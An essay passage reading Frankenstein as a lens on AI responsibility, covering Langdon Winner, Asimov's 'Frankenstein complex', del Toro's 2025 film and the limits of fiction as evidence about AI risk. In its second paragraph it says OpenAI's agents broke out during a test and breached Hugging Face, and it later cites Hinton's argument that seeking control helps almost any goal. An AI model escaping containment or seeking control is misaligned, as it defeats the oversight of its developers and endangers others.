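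Winner blamed two opposite beliefs for Victor's helplessness. Victor was sure at first that his creation would be perfect, and later that it was a disaster he could do nothing about. Both beliefs excused him from finding the creature a place in the world. Even the plan to make the creature a companion used more technology to solve a problem that technology had caused. Winner is a little too kind to the creature, though, because he describes William's death as unintentional.

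Applied to AI, this reading means deciding before a system's release what work it will do, who will answer for it and how the people affected can object. Winner thought that the decision to adopt a technology usually matters far more than the rules for using it, and that regulators may only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on existing practices. A school that followed him would ask whether it wanted an AI tutor at all before it wrote rules for using one. But governing deployment would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Safeguards against that kind of failure have to be in place while developers are building and testing a system.

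Winner also wrote about AI directly. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer might set up a system that evolved beyond his understanding, and that he would then not deserve full responsibility or credit for what it did. Winner asked what would stop such a program from developing "a lethal edge". The programmer could not, because on Minsky's account he did not understand the program and was not fully responsible for it.

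He feared that large organisations made this problem worse, because everyone in them has an excuse. Those who carry out an action can say they were following orders, and those who gave the orders can say they did not know what was happening. Victor has no such excuse, because he worked alone. If a large AI model did serious harm, thousands of engineers, managers, investors and users might each have contributed a little, and there might be no single person to blame as there is in the novel.

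Philosophy Talk's *Can Technologies Be Monstrous?* adds that the novel does not condemn technology in general. The creature loves language and books, which are also technologies, and how dangerous a technology is depends on what it is and how people use it. The article also says there is a decent case that Victor was simply negligent. If so, the novel has a more modest lesson about ordinary care, which would apply to a badly designed bridge as well as to AI.

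### The "Frankenstein complex"

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He thought that engineers would build safeguards into robots as they do into other dangerous tools, and in the 1940s he gave his fictional robots three laws. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". In many of his stories, the public holds this fear as a prejudice, not understanding how safe the robots are.

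But in Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947), one of the stories in which he used the phrase, the fear is justified. Engineers at a research station have weakened the First Law in a few robots, which no longer have to rescue people from harm. One of them hides among a group of normal robots that look identical, and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin wants to destroy the whole group to be safe. A colleague tells her she is showing a Frankenstein complex. He admits it has some justification, but reminds her they have only modified the law. When Calvin identifies the robot, it attacks her.

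The phrase makes an effective dismissal because a "complex" is a psychological problem, which people normally treat or ignore rather than answer with reasons. Winner predicted that critics would dismiss his own book this way, calling his ideas "Frankensteinian", part of a discredited myth or a projection by people who could not cope with the world. He replied by asking, "Does the point refer to the book or the motion picture?" In the film, as he summarised it, an assistant steals a criminal's brain by mistake and the monster goes on a rampage until the townspeople kill him. The trouble in the film comes from a faulty part, but Shelley's creature has no such defect, and Winner thought that the questions her novel raises about responsibility deserved an answer.

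Opponents of technology use the name as well. In 1992 Paul Lewis, a professor of English, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to the New York Times attacking genetically modified crops. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of a Latour essay it published, mentions the terrible mutants that such words bring to mind. A label like this is easy to remember, but it also lets the other side reply that the opposition comes from horror films, and neither the label nor the reply gives any information about the crops.

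### Del Toro and the technology executives

The film director Guillermo del Toro released his *Frankenstein* in October 2025. He told Michigan Public (2025) that month that his concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". He had wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", because Victor creates something without considering the consequences. He also thought people should pause and consider where they were going. When somebody emailed to ask his position on AI, he answered, "I'd rather die." A week later WBUR (2025) quoted the comparison to tech bros in a radio programme about what the novel can teach people about AI.

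Del Toro criticised the makers' character and made no prediction about what AI will do. His criticism fits executives who release products without thinking about the effects. It is less apt for those who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, because they had considered the consequences, at least in public, and continued anyway. They may be more to blame than Victor, who did not think ahead, or less to blame if they were right that careful companies should lead. Hamilton's Waldman, who stays and glories in his work, resembles them more than either Victor does.

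Del Toro also changed the ending. In his film, the dying Victor asks the creature to forgive him, and the creature does. People who have seen the film but not read the book may therefore remember Victor as a repentant inventor, which he is not in Shelley's novel.

### What fiction can prove

A novelist can make readers notice a possibility they had overlooked. Victor, for example, worries that the companion might not honour her mate's promise, whereas readers might easily assume that an agreement with one artificial being would cover the next. But the story doesn't show whether this problem arises for AI. That depends on how developers train successive models, which researchers can investigate without the novel. A vivid description also doesn't show that something is physically possible, and the 1818 preface calls the animation of the creature impossible as a physical fact.

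Fiction can also help people think about moral relations, as invented cases like Williams's lorry driver do in philosophy. If readers agree that Victor owed the creature something, they have a reason to accept that makers can have duties to what they make. They can then test the idea by changing the details, for example by imagining that the creature felt nothing. Victor would still have had a duty to protect William and Justine from the creature, but it is hard to see what he would have owed to the creature.

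Latour's parallel treats these two duties as one, but a genetically modified crop does not suffer when its makers neglect it. Likewise, if an AI system has no feelings, its developers' duties are to the people it affects, and the creature's complaint about his misery does not apply. If a future system could suffer, the complaint might apply directly.

A novel cannot show how often creating an artificial being would lead to disaster. Stories about such beings often end with the maker's ruin because that makes a good plot, and Frankenstein would have been a duller book if Victor had brought up his creature kindly. Even if nine in ten such stories ended in disaster, we would learn something about writers and audiences but nothing about the chance of a disaster with AI. The lists of regretful inventors have a similar selection effect, although the people on them were real.

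Stories can distort people's sense of probability. In a study published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people that year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability on average, because the added detail made the story easier to believe. But a flood caused by a California earthquake cannot be more likely than a flood anywhere in North America from any cause.

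*Frankenstein* has a great deal of detail. For a similar disaster to happen, a maker must succeed, abandon the result, and fail to warn anyone. The creation must then survive alone, meet with rejection and turn to violence. If each of these six steps had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of

0.7⁶ ≈ 12 per cent.

The figures are invented, but any long sequence of uncertain steps has the same problem. However, a low probability for this one story would not make AI safe. A system could do great harm without anyone abandoning or mistreating it, and the total risk includes every route to disaster.

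Dismissing a fear as "Frankenstein" is also a mistake, because where a belief comes from does not determine whether it is true. Someone who fears dogs only because of a frightening book may still be facing a dangerous dog. The label has one fair use. If many people fear AI because they have seen the same films, the number of frightened people is poor evidence of danger, but the arguments should still be examined, whatever first made people think of them.

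Restating an argument about AI without mentioning the novel shows whether it depends on the story. Hinton's argument that control is a useful subgoal for almost any task is just as strong without Victor, and anyone who rejects it still has to explain what is wrong with it. The argument that AI will turn on its makers because the creature turned on Victor loses its only supporting reason.
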